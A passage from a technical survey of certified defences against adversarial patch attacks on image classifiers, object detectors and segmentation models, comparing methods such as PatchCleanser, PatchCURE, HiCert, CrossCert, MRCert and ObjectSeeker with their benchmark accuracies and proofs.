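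Traffic signs are an extreme case. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes, Saxena and colleagues certified only 1.7% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image with a small, normally trained convolutional network, and 4.8% with ResNet-50. The small network mislabelled about 3% of signs when one mask lay at the border, but 50–59% when it lay over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test set was certified, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits.

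Double masking with the normally trained networks didn't help against actual patches either. ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of attacked signs correctly without the defence and 74.6% with it.

### Training on masked pictures

The defender can train the network to classify masked images more accurately without changing the proof. The standard method is Cutout, which Xiang and colleagues applied by blanking out two random 128 × 128 squares in each training image. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, this raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for a ViT. On images of house numbers, the ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%.

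Saxena and colleagues instead trained on the defence's own masks. Their mask-aware training covers part of every training picture with a pair of masks from the set of 36. It picks one mask at random from the whole set, and half the time it picks the other from the 16 nearest the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. With the defence, clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.2% for the small network and from 96.1% to 93.7% for ResNet-50. The defended ResNet-50 now reached 85.7% accuracy against actual patches.

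Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test pictures and trained each network once per setting. Sampling error is about two points either way, small next to a gain of 55. The choice of baseline matters more, because they label the normally trained network "original PatchCleanser", while Xiang and colleagues use Cutout by default. The jump that Xiang and colleagues report on house numbers suggests that Cutout alone might have recovered much of the loss on signs. Saxena and colleagues don't test this, and they don't train without the preference for central masks to measure what it adds.

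In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) found little difference on other datasets between training with Cutout and training with random pairs of the defence's own masks. For a ViT on ImageNet with a 2% patch, certified accuracy was 61.2% with Cutout and 60.5% with the defence's masks. Results for signs may differ because their symbols are always in the same place.

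Training on the masks that raise the classifier's loss most did help. Finding the worst pair exactly would take 666 runs of the network per training image. Saha and colleagues approximate it in 71 runs with Greedy Cutout, which tries each mask alone, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, and then looks for the worst second mask to add.

A faster version first finds the worst of nine coarser masks, each 100 pixels wide, and then tries only the four 69-pixel masks that together cover the same area. Doing this for each of the two masks takes 26 runs. For a ResNet on ImageNet with a 3% patch, checked with the nine-mask set, the fast version certified 51.2% of images. Searching all pairs in that set certified 51.6%, masking the regions that an explanation tool marked as most important to the prediction certified 46.9%, and random masks certified 45.1%.

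With 36 masks at test time, the gains over Cutout were:

| Certified accuracy | Random Cutout | Worst-mask training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT, 2% patch | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT, 3% patch | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 3% patch | 50.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT, 2.4% patch | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| House numbers, ViT, 2.4% patch | 67.5% | 76.8% |

The ViT's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one point. Training cannot help with images in which two masks hide the whole object, so the gains come from images that still show something recognisable.

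### Running time

In tests by Xiang and colleagues, reducing the number of masks from 36 to four cut PatchCleanser's time per picture from 672 to 79 milliseconds. An undefended ViT took 16.7 milliseconds on the same graphics card. Using four masks also lowered the share of 5,000 ImageNet pictures certified against a patch covering 2% of the picture, from 62.2% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 82.7%.

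These times correspond to about 40 and 5 runs of the classifier, so most pictures need little more than the first round. An attacker can make the defence much slower by making the masked pictures disagree. In the worst case, the algorithm must classify all 666 versions, which would take about 11 seconds at the same speed. The variant that compares masks in pairs needs at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs and has the same certified accuracy, but slightly lower clean accuracy.

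The four-mask version certifies fewer images, even though the classifier has to be right on only 10 masked versions of each image instead of 666. Each mask must be 128 × 128 pixels so that the four together cover every position of a 32 × 32 patch. Two of them can hide 63% of the image, which makes the masked versions much harder to classify.

### Running only part of the network repeatedly

PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every mask, while PatchGuard runs its network once but is less accurate because of its small receptive fields. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. It runs the first layers once, with small receptive fields, so that the patch corrupts only a limited block of features. It then applies double masking to the resulting feature map and runs only the remaining layers, which have large receptive fields, for each mask.

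PatchCURE restricts a ViT's attention in the early layers to fixed groups of tiles. The groups are the same in every restricted layer, so a tile's receptive field stays within its group throughout those layers. One version uses full-height bands two tiles (32 pixels) wide, and another uses squares of 2 × 2 tiles. A 32-pixel patch can straddle two neighbouring bands, which corrupts up to 4 of the 14 columns of tiles. With square groups, the patch corrupts at most a 4 × 4 block, or 16 of the 196 tiles.

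The window formula for receptive fields gives the features that the patch can change. The certificate then follows from applying the double-masking theorem to the feature map instead of the image. Training applies random masks to the same feature map.

The defender chooses how many of ViT-B's 12 attention layers to restrict. Restricting none gives PatchCleanser. Restricting all 12 leaves only an average and one linear layer to repeat, which takes so little computation that the defence runs almost as fast as an ordinary ViT. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, the results were:

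| Defence | Restricted layers | Clean | Certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, bands | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, bands | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, bands | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, bands | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
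| PatchCleanser, fast setting | – | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, accurate setting | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version of double masking is the main advance. It certifies 44.2% of images, while PatchGuard certifies 26.0% at about the same speed. It also certifies more than the voting defences built on vision transformers, which are at least nine times slower.

With band masks, reducing the number of restricted layers from 12 to 0 mainly restores clean accuracy. It adds only 3.6 points of certified accuracy and makes the defence almost ten times slower. Changing the masks from bands to squares raises certified accuracy much more, from 47.8% to 61.6%, because squares hide less of the picture, but it requires many more runs. PatchCURE is not the best defence at every speed in the table. Its version with one-tile bands and no restricted layers reaches 53.8% certified accuracy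 at 8.3 pictures per second, and PatchCleanser's fast setting is both faster and more robust.

Bands work poorly when a narrow strip holds most of the evidence. A full-height band can probably hide most of a digit. With bands and six restricted layers, PatchCURE certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images but only 33.8% of house-number images against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser certified 71.7% of house-number images against a slightly larger patch.

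### CertMask and its coverage argument

For CertMask's single round of masking, Lyu and colleagues derive the masks from the position of the patch's centre. Along one axis, a mask of length M hides all of a patch of length p if the patch's centre lies in the middle M − p pixels of the mask. Laying these middle stretches end to end along a picture of length L covers every position, which takes

⌈L/(M − p)⌉

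masks. To cover each position c times, CertMask writes c as a product a·b and places the masks a times more densely along one axis and b times more densely along the other. The total for a square picture is then

⌈a·L/(M − p)⌉ · ⌈b·L/(M − p)⌉

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks and c = 3 × 2 = 6. With L = 224 and p = 32, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, each requiring one run of the classifier. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs on most unattacked pictures and never more than 666. As Lyu and colleagues claim, CertMask's cost grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but with their settings a single round needs more runs than PatchCleanser's worst case. They report no running times.

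The smaller masks are an advantage because each hides 4.6% of the image, compared with 8.2% for PatchCleanser's. Besides the 75.5% on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report 96.4% on CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

Their four theorems assume one rectangular patch of known size and masks larger than the patch. They establish how many masks are necessary and how close one way of placing them comes to that minimum, but the voting rule needs two further assumptions. First, each patch position must lie inside exactly c masks, whereas the theorems count positions covered at least c times. Second, only those c masks may give the right label. This fails easily, because a mask that hides all but a sliver of the patch will often give the right label too. The count then exceeds c, and the rule falls back on the majority label, which the attacker may control.

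With a 3% patch, CertMask's reported accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.0% as c rises from 1 to 6, although extra coverage is supposed to strengthen the guarantee. This suggests that an image counts as certified when the classifier is right under each mask on its own, since more masks would then mean more chances to be wrong. That condition is enough to detect an attack. A mask that hides the patch will give the right label, so the masks will either all agree on that label or disagree and reveal the attack. Minority Reports, a detection defence that Xiang and colleagues ran with PatchCleanser's masks, reached 74.3% on the same benchmark. CertMask's 75.5% is close to that, and a detection figure is probably the fairer comparison.

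Lyu and colleagues also try covering each position six times by repeating the same masks. The accuracies are exactly the same as for c = 1, because a network gives identical images the same label.

### The best ImageNet results

Excluding CertMask, PatchCleanser with worst-mask training has the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet among these defences. Saha and colleagues certified 66.5% of images against a 1% patch with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. With a ViT, they certified 63.1% against a 2% patch and 62.3% against a 3% patch. Lyu and colleagues report 64.9% against a 2% patch for what appears to be the same method, slightly more than its developers reported.

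| ImageNet, 2% patch | Clean | Reported certified | Proof that the right label is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, Cutout training | 83.9% | 62.1% | Yes |
| PatchCURE, squares, no restricted layers | 82.5% | 61.6% | Yes |
| PatchCleanser, worst-mask training | 82.0% | 63.1% | Yes |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | No |

The three certified results are within 1.5 points of each other, and differences in training data may explain part of the gap. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, while PatchCURE used only the standard ImageNet training set. When Xiang, Wu and their co-authors retrained PatchCleanser without the extra images, its certified accuracy fell to 61.1%.

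## What does a patch certificate promise once a system is deployed?

A deployed system receives unlabeled images that may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser has 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, so its operator can expect it to classify about six in ten similar images correctly under any attack with a patch covering 2% of the image, but the output doesn't show which images those are.

Running the certification check on each incoming picture doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues proved that if a patch changes the classifier's label for a certified picture, the patched picture fails the check, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser still returns the right label, but without a certificate.

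### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

Disagreement between the labels predicted under different masks is still a useful sign of an attack, and is enough for a detection certificate, which allows the system to raise an alarm instead of returning the right label.

Minority Reports hides one region of the picture at a time and compares the resulting labels. Later defences such as PatchCensor and ViP do this with a covering mask set, and raise an alarm if any masked picture gets a different label from the unmasked one. Under this rule, a clean, labelled picture has a detection certificate if the classifier is right under every mask. If a patch then causes a wrong label, the mask that hides the patch still gives the correct one, and the mismatch raises the alarm.

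With the usual 36 masks, this check takes 36 runs of the classifier instead of PatchCleanser's 666, and each masked picture is missing only one region. More pictures therefore pass, which is how Minority Reports reached 74.3% on ImageNet with PatchCleanser's masks. However, the settings that raise Minority Reports' certified accuracy lower its clean accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%, although PatchCleanser's guarantee is stronger.

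The original Minority Reports was also slow. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, quote an estimate of almost a month to process ImageNet.

A more basic weakness of detection is that an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose. Any patch that makes the masked labels disagree will set it off and stop the system from giving an answer. An officer can take over at a border gate, but as Xiang and colleagues point out, a fully autonomous car has no human driver to do so.

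### Using the classifier's confidence

To reduce false alarms, PatchGuard++ raises an alarm only if a masked version of a picture gets a different label from the unmasked picture, and the confidence in the masked version's label is above a threshold τ between 0 and 1. But it also certifies fewer pictures, because every masked version must get the right label with confidence above τ. Otherwise, when a patch changes the label, the version with the patch masked might get the right label with too little confidence to raise the alarm.

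*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes HiCert, which treats low confidence as a reason to raise an alarm. HiCert raises an alarm unless every masked version of a picture gets the same label as the unmasked picture, with a confidence of at least τ. It certifies a clean picture if each masked version gets either the right label or a wrong label with a confidence below τ.

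In the paper's example, the classifier reads a German 50 km/h sign correctly without a mask but as 100 km/h under some masks, so the agreement rule can't certify the sign. An attacker can put the patch where one of those masks would hide it and design the patch so that the classifier also reads every other version as 100. All the versions then agree, and the attack goes undetected.

Now suppose that τ is 0.8 and that the classifier's confidence in "100" under those masks is 0.6. The mask that hides the patch produces the same picture as before the attack, so the confidence is still 0.6. If the unmasked label is "100", the alarm goes off because this confidence is below τ. Any other wrong label sets off the alarm because it disagrees with the masked label.

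Zhou and colleagues compared the three rules on ImageNet with a 2% patch, using a vision transformer with 82.5% clean accuracy:

| Rule | Certified | Certified, and silent when unattacked | Correctly classified clean pictures that raise an alarm | Misclassified clean pictures that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% |
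| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% | 98.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 6.1% |

HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is close to the clean accuracy of 82.5%, but the defence raises an alarm on nearly half of the unattacked pictures it classifies correctly. At τ = 1, it would raise an alarm on every picture and certify all of them. Certified accuracy is therefore of little use for judging a detection defence without the false alarm rate.

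The third column is a better measure of how useful the certificates are, and HiCert and PatchGuard++ have identical values there at the same τ. PatchGuard++ lets most of the remaining pictures through without any guarantee, while HiCert raises an alarm. HiCert suits a checkpoint where a missed attack is much worse than an extra inspection.

HiCert also helps with pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. PatchCensor and ViP guarantee only that they detect a change in the classifier's label, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps an existing wrong label and suppresses the alarm. The agreement rule can require the true label instead, but this rarely works for misclassified pictures. Of the 8,751 that Zhou and colleagues examined on ImageNet, only one got the right label under every mask. HiCert with τ = 0.8 certified about two thirds of the misclassified pictures,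 which means it always raises an alarm on them, with or without a patch.

An attack experiment in the same paper suggests that pictures without a certificate are often actually vulnerable. With a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, the attack got past the agreement rule on almost every picture the rule couldn't certify. On the traffic signs, where the classifier is much more accurate, it succeeded on just over a quarter of the uncertified pictures.

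### The right label without an alarm

CrossCert aims to stop attackers from forcing an alarm, at least on some pictures. Adding an alarm to PatchCleanser isn't straightforward. PatchCleanser recovers the label by resolving disagreements between predictions on masked pictures, but the agreement rule raises an alarm at any such disagreement, so the combined system would recover the right label and then warn the user not to trust it.

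Zhou and colleagues instead compare PatchCleanser with a voting defence, which labels many narrow bands of the picture and counts the votes. CrossCert works as follows:

1. It runs PatchCleanser and returns its label.
2. It runs the voting defence on the same picture.
3. It raises an alarm if the two labels differ, or if PatchCleanser reached its label only through its fallback, the majority label of the first round.

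The third step required a small change to PatchCleanser. In the original algorithm, an attacked picture with a valid certificate can still end up with the majority label, because the second round tests only the masks that disagree with the majority. CrossCert tests every first-round mask, so these pictures always get their label earlier and don't set off the alarm.

If both defences certify a clean picture with the same label, no allowed patch can change either result. CrossCert then always returns the right label and never raises an alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this an unwavering certificate, which is stronger than a recovery certificate.

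For a detection certificate, it is enough that the two defences can never make the same mistake. CrossCert goes through the patch positions and lists the labels that each defence might return without an alarm:

- A wrong label is possible for PatchCleanser only if the clean picture already gets that label under one mask, or a pair of masks, that hides the position.
- A rival label is possible for the voting defence if its untouched votes, plus all the votes the patch can change, could at least equal the winner's untouched votes.

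If the lists never share a wrong label at the same position, any successful attack produces a disagreement and therefore an alarm. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the results were:

| Patch | Clean | Detection | Recovery | Right label and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |

Comparing the lists of possible labels adds only about two percentage points to detection against a 2% patch, over a simpler version that uses only the two defences' certificates. ViP certified 74.0% for detection in the same experiments, but an attacker can always force it to raise an alarm. With CrossCert, the attacker can't force an alarm on at least 39.5% of pictures. The last column can't exceed the certified accuracy of the weaker defence, the voting one.

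If CrossCert raises no alarm, the operator still can't conclude that the picture has a certificate, because a patch may have fooled both defences in the same way.

### A certificate for a picture that may already contain a patch

MRCert, from October 2026, lets the operator check the incoming picture itself. It relies on a symmetry that Maksym Yatsura and colleagues used in 2023. If a picture z is the original x with a patch on some region, then x is also z with a patch on that region. So if a check on z proves that the defence would give the same label to z and to every patched version of z, x would get that label too. The check needs neither x nor its true label.

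The difficulty is that z may contain a real patch, and the patched versions of z contain another, so the defence has to handle two patches. MRCert uses up to four masks at once and chooses the label in this order:

1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked picture, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that label.
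3. If there is none, it looks for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added.
4. If that fails too, it returns the label of the unmasked picture.

PatchCleanser adds one more mask when it tests a first-round label. MRCert adds two because the image may contain two patches, and it needs one added mask for each to be sure of detecting a wrong label.

The certificate requires one more mask than the rule that produced the label, to allow for one more patch. If the label came from step 1, every set of three masks must give it. If it came from step 2, some mask must give a label that does not change when any three further masks are added. MRCert issues no certificate for labels from the last two steps.

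For example, suppose each pixel in a row of twelve originally holds one dog point, and each mask covers any two adjacent pixels. An attacker replaces pixels 4 and 5 with a patch that has 20 fox points in pixel 4 and nothing in pixel 5. The unmasked label is "fox", but masking pixels 4 and 5 gives "dog", so step 1 fails. That mask leaves ten dog points, and any two further masks leave at least six, so step 2 returns "dog". Three further masks leave at least four, so the label also gets a certificate.

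The certificate concerns the label the defence would give the original image, which may not be the true label. If the 20 fox points had been part of the scene and nobody had attacked the image, MRCert would still have returned "dog" with the same certificate.

Researchers can also check in advance, on clean, labelled pictures, whether a certificate will be available after an attack. If all sets of four masks give the right label, every patched version of the picture will get both the right label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. They compared MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, and with a voting defence:

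| | Clean | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Round trip, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Round trip, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 63.5% | Impossible | 53.4% | Impossible |
| Voting defence | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The clean accuracies are for the 32-pixel setting. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the picture and a 16-pixel patch covers 0.5%. Against the usual 32-pixel patch, MRCert can guarantee a certificate after an attack for about one picture in six. The voting defence can do so for slightly fewer pictures, and its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

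In an attack on 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures on which the patch had fooled the undefended classifier. With 32-pixel patches, the figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE certified none of them at either size. But PatchCURE classified 62.2% of the pictures with 32-pixel patches correctly, compared with 49.0% for MRCert, so an operator who uses MRCert gets certificates for some pictures but more wrong labels overall.

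MRCert's proof assumes that the input image is either clean or has one patch of at most the allowed size, but the check cannot confirm this. If a much larger patch made the classifier output "fox" under every set of masks, MRCert would return "fox" with a certificate.

### Other shapes and several patches

The standard benchmark assumes a single square patch, and certified accuracy falls considerably without that assumption. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 500 random ImageNet pictures:

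| Allowed attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the pixels | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% of the pixels | 49.8% |
| One square, 2% of the pixels | 63.2% |
| Two squares, 1% of the pixels each | 45.8% |

With 500 pictures, each figure has a sampling error of about four points either way, much less than the drops of 17 and 18 points.

Thousands of rectangles cover at most 1% of a 224 × 224 picture, which is 501 pixels, but the defender doesn't need separate masks for each. Six shapes are enough to contain them all:

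| Patch height | Greatest possible width | Shape that contains it (height × width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85–224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

In each row, the smallest height determines the greatest width. For instance, a patch at least 13 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide, which is 501/13 rounded down. The defender builds masks for all six shapes and combines them into one set. Every allowed rectangle then lies inside one of the masks, and the double-masking proof applies unchanged.

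The larger set makes certification harder. With six masks along each axis, the formulas for mask size give 156 masks, so there are 12,246 combinations to check instead of 666. Some of the masks are also much larger. A patch 5 pixels high and 224 wide needs strips 41 pixels high across the full width. Two of these strips hide 37% of the image, compared with 12% for two of the masks used against a square patch covering 1% of the image.

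The proof covers only upright rectangles and patches that fit inside them. A thin diagonal strip could have fewer than 501 pixels and still not fit inside any of the six shapes.

To defend against K patches, the defender treats every combination of K masks as a single mask, since one of these combinations hides all the patches. A picture is then certified only if the model labels it correctly under every combination of 2K masks. With 36 basic masks, the model must label 66,711 masked versions of each picture for two patches and about 2.4 million for three.

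Certifying against two 1% patches also requires hiding more of the picture than certifying against one 2% patch, even though the total number of patch pixels is the same. The masks have to hide four regions instead of two, up to 24% of the picture compared with 16%. This probably explains most of the gap between 45.8% and 63.2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence could certify a single picture against two larger patches of 48 × 48 pixels. They also sketch a version of MRCert for any number of patches, but leave its proof to future work.

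### Patches larger than the defender expected

The defender has to choose the largest patch size, in pixels, that the certificate covers, but a sticker of a given size covers more pixels as the camera gets closer. Overestimating this size lowers certified accuracy somewhat and clean accuracy very little. PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images with masks built for a 32 × 32 patch and 46.1% with masks built for a 64 × 64 patch, but the guarantee then covers every patch that fits inside the larger square.

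Underestimating the patch size by one pixel invalidates the proof. The masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64, one pixel past the end of the first mask, and the next mask starts one pixel too late to cover it. Along each axis, 4 of the 192 possible positions have this problem. In the whole image, no single mask fully covers the patch at 1,520 of the 36,864 possible positions, or about 4%.

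An attacker who knows the masks can choose one of those positions, which leaves a strip of the patch one pixel wide visible under the best mask. That strip might be too small to fool the classifier, but the guarantee no longer applies, even to pictures that passed the certification check.

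## Do patch guarantees extend to detection, segmentation and robot control?

The certificates described so far protect a single label for a whole image. Object detectors instead draw a labelled box around each object, segmentation models label every pixel, and robot control models output movements. Researchers have extended patch guarantees to all three, but each time they had to change what was guaranteed.

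### Certifying that a patch cannot hide an object

In benchmarks, a detector's box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and closely matches the true box. No defence can guarantee such a box when a patch may cover half of the object. Certified detectors therefore address only hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object such as a pedestrian. Each certificate covers one object, and certified recall is the share of labelled objects in a test set that have a certificate.

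Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, run an ordinary detector alongside a BagNet, whose small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can reach. The BagNet produces an objectness map, a grid of ones and zeros that marks where there seems to be an object of any kind. DetectorGuard works as follows:

1. A window of 8 × 8 features slides over the BagNet's grid and adds up the evidence for each class, counting negative values as zero.
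2. Each place in the grid sums the results of all the windows that contain it. It becomes a one if its total for any object class is high enough.
3. Each box from the ordinary detector erases the ones inside it.
4. If the remaining ones form a dense cluster, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary detector's boxes.

If the BagNet misses an object that the ordinary detector finds, the system keeps the box, so the BagNet's mistakes have little effect when there is no attack. On VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, the average precision of the detector YOLOv4 fell from 92.9% to 92.4%, with false alarms on 4.0% of images.

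To certify an object, the test goes through the patch positions and sets all the evidence within the patch's reach to zero, which is the worst an attacker can do. If a dense cluster of ones remains inside the object's true box at every position, then under any such attack either the ordinary detector returns a box that overlaps the object or the cluster triggers the alarm.

This guarantee holds even if the box covers only a small part of the object and has the wrong label. Xiang and Mittal argue that a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still brake. An attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose, as with other detection certificates.

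### Masking half the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) needs no alarm and works with any detector. Its masks don't depend on the patch's size, whereas PatchCleanser's proof fails if the patch is a pixel larger than the defender expected. ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and runs the detector twice for each line, masking one side and then the other. If the patch doesn't cross a line, masking the side that contains it removes it completely, and the detector may still recognise the visible part of the object.

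The detector produces many boxes for the same object across these 120 masked pictures. ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the unmasked picture, and discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box with the same label from the unmasked picture. It merges similar boxes among those left and returns the result together with the unmasked picture's boxes.

An attacker controls the unmasked picture's boxes and could use them to get a correct box discarded. The certificate has to show that this doesn't help. Suppose the object's true box has 10,000 pixels, and under a mask that hides the patch the detector draws a box around 5,000 of them. Any box that causes this one to be discarded must cover more than 3,000 of those pixels, so the output still includes a box over at least 30% of the object. If the masked picture's box also takes in 1,000 pixels outside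 the object, the guaranteed overlap falls to 0.6 × 6,000 − 1,000 = 2,600 pixels. In general, the guaranteed share of the object is

(0.6 × area of the masked picture's box − its area outside the object) / area of the object

The object is certified if, for every patch position, some mask that hides the patch gives a box for which this share exceeds a threshold T. The standard evaluation uses T = 0, so any overlap counts. The condition doesn't limit the box's size, so a box around the whole picture would satisfy it. It also doesn't stop a patch from creating boxes where there are no objects.

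Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences using the detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the picture. They set the detector to find 80% of objects on VOC and 60% on COCO, a harder benchmark with 80 classes, when there is no attack:

| Patch position | VOC: DetectorGuard | VOC: ObjectSeeker | COCO: DetectorGuard | COCO: ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
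| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| Overlapping the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

"Far" means a gap of more than 10% of the picture's height or width. ObjectSeeker's figures also guarantee the right label, unlike DetectorGuard's. If the attacker can put the patch anywhere, the last row applies, so ObjectSeeker certifies fewer than one in five objects. Many objects are small. Xiang and Mittal found that more than 15% of VOC objects and 44% of COCO objects were smaller than their 32 × 32 patch on 416 × 416 pictures.

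Xiang and colleagues also tested 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, using every combination of two masks. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches overlapping it.

ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image to achieve its higher recall. DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an ordinary detector on one GPU, and it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the time limit is less than about 20 times the detector's running time.

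### Detector defences without a proof

Most defences for object detectors have no certificate. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of them with two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, on detecting people. In the main test of the nine, patches designed to hide people reduced average precision to 30.7%, averaged over 11 undefended detectors. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find and remove patches, raised it to 76.5%.

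The patches in that test were not designed to counter the defences. When Zheng and colleagues tailored patches to each defence, many of the defences failed. The attack easily got past SAC, which locates the patch with a segmentation network, and beat Local Gradient Smoothing by making the patch smoother. PAD, which relies on a large segmentation model, was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing a patch through such a complex model. That difficulty is weak evidence of robustness, because Digital Watermarking also blocked gradients until Chiang and colleagues found a way around it.

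Against a single patch that was not designed to evade any defence, seven of the nine uncertified defences beat the certified method ObjectSeeker on the detector YOLOv3. Average precision was 69.2% for ObjectSeeker and 68.5% for DetectorGuard, which is also certified, compared with 87.4% for the uncertified NutNet. But this comparison leaves out adaptive attacks, which certificates protect against. NutNet would be the better choice for an operator who expects only ready-made patches. Against an attacker who adapts to the defence, the certified methods provide a proof for only a minority of objects.

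### Labelling every pixel

A semantic segmentation model assigns each pixel a class such as "road" or "sky", so the certificate applies to one pixel at a time. Masking alone isn't enough, because the model must also label the pixels under the mask. Demasked Smoothing, introduced in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022), therefore fills in the masked areas with an image-reconstruction model before segmentation. It works with any segmentation model without retraining it.

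For recovery, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked versions, each showing every fifth column. It reconstructs and segments each version, then gives each pixel the label that most versions assign it. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two versions. If all five agree on a pixel in the clean image, at least three will still agree under attack, and the pixel's label cannot change. The proof holds even if the reconstruction is poor, because the untouched versions go through the same steps as they would without the patch.

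To detect a patch, the method uses masks that each hide only one column and together cover every patch position. It returns the segmentation of the unmasked picture and raises an alarm on any pixel where a masked version disagrees. A pixel is certified if every masked version of the clean picture gives it the same label as the unmasked picture. As with whole-picture labels, if a patch then changes the pixel's label, the version that hides the patch still gives the original label, which triggers the alarm. Yatsura and colleagues count only correctly labeled pixels in the certified share they report.

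They tested both methods on ADE20K, a benchmark with 150 classes, using the segmentation model BEiT-B:

| | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, averaged over classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Clean segmentation score (53.1% undefended) | 53.1% | 24.9% |

The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. Recovery more than halves this score even without an attack, because each version shows only a fifth of the picture. The certified pixels also belong mostly to large areas such as sky, road and buildings, and recovery guarantees on average only 13% of a class's pixels. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged, but it raises false alarms on 20% of all pixels, or almost a quarter of those the model labels correctly.

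### Several labels for one picture

A multi-label classifier lists every type of object in a picture. *PatchDEMUX* splits this task into a yes-or-no decision for each class and applies an existing defence, such as PatchCleanser, to each one. Because the network makes all these decisions at once, the classes can share the same masked pictures, and the defence takes little more time than it does for a single label.

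The certificate becomes a lower bound on precision and recall. Suppose a picture contains a person, a car and a dog, and the certification test succeeds for the person and the car, so certified recall is 2/3. If the test also fails to rule out two classes that aren't in the picture, an attacker might add both to the predictions, so certified precision is 2/(2 + 2) = 50%.

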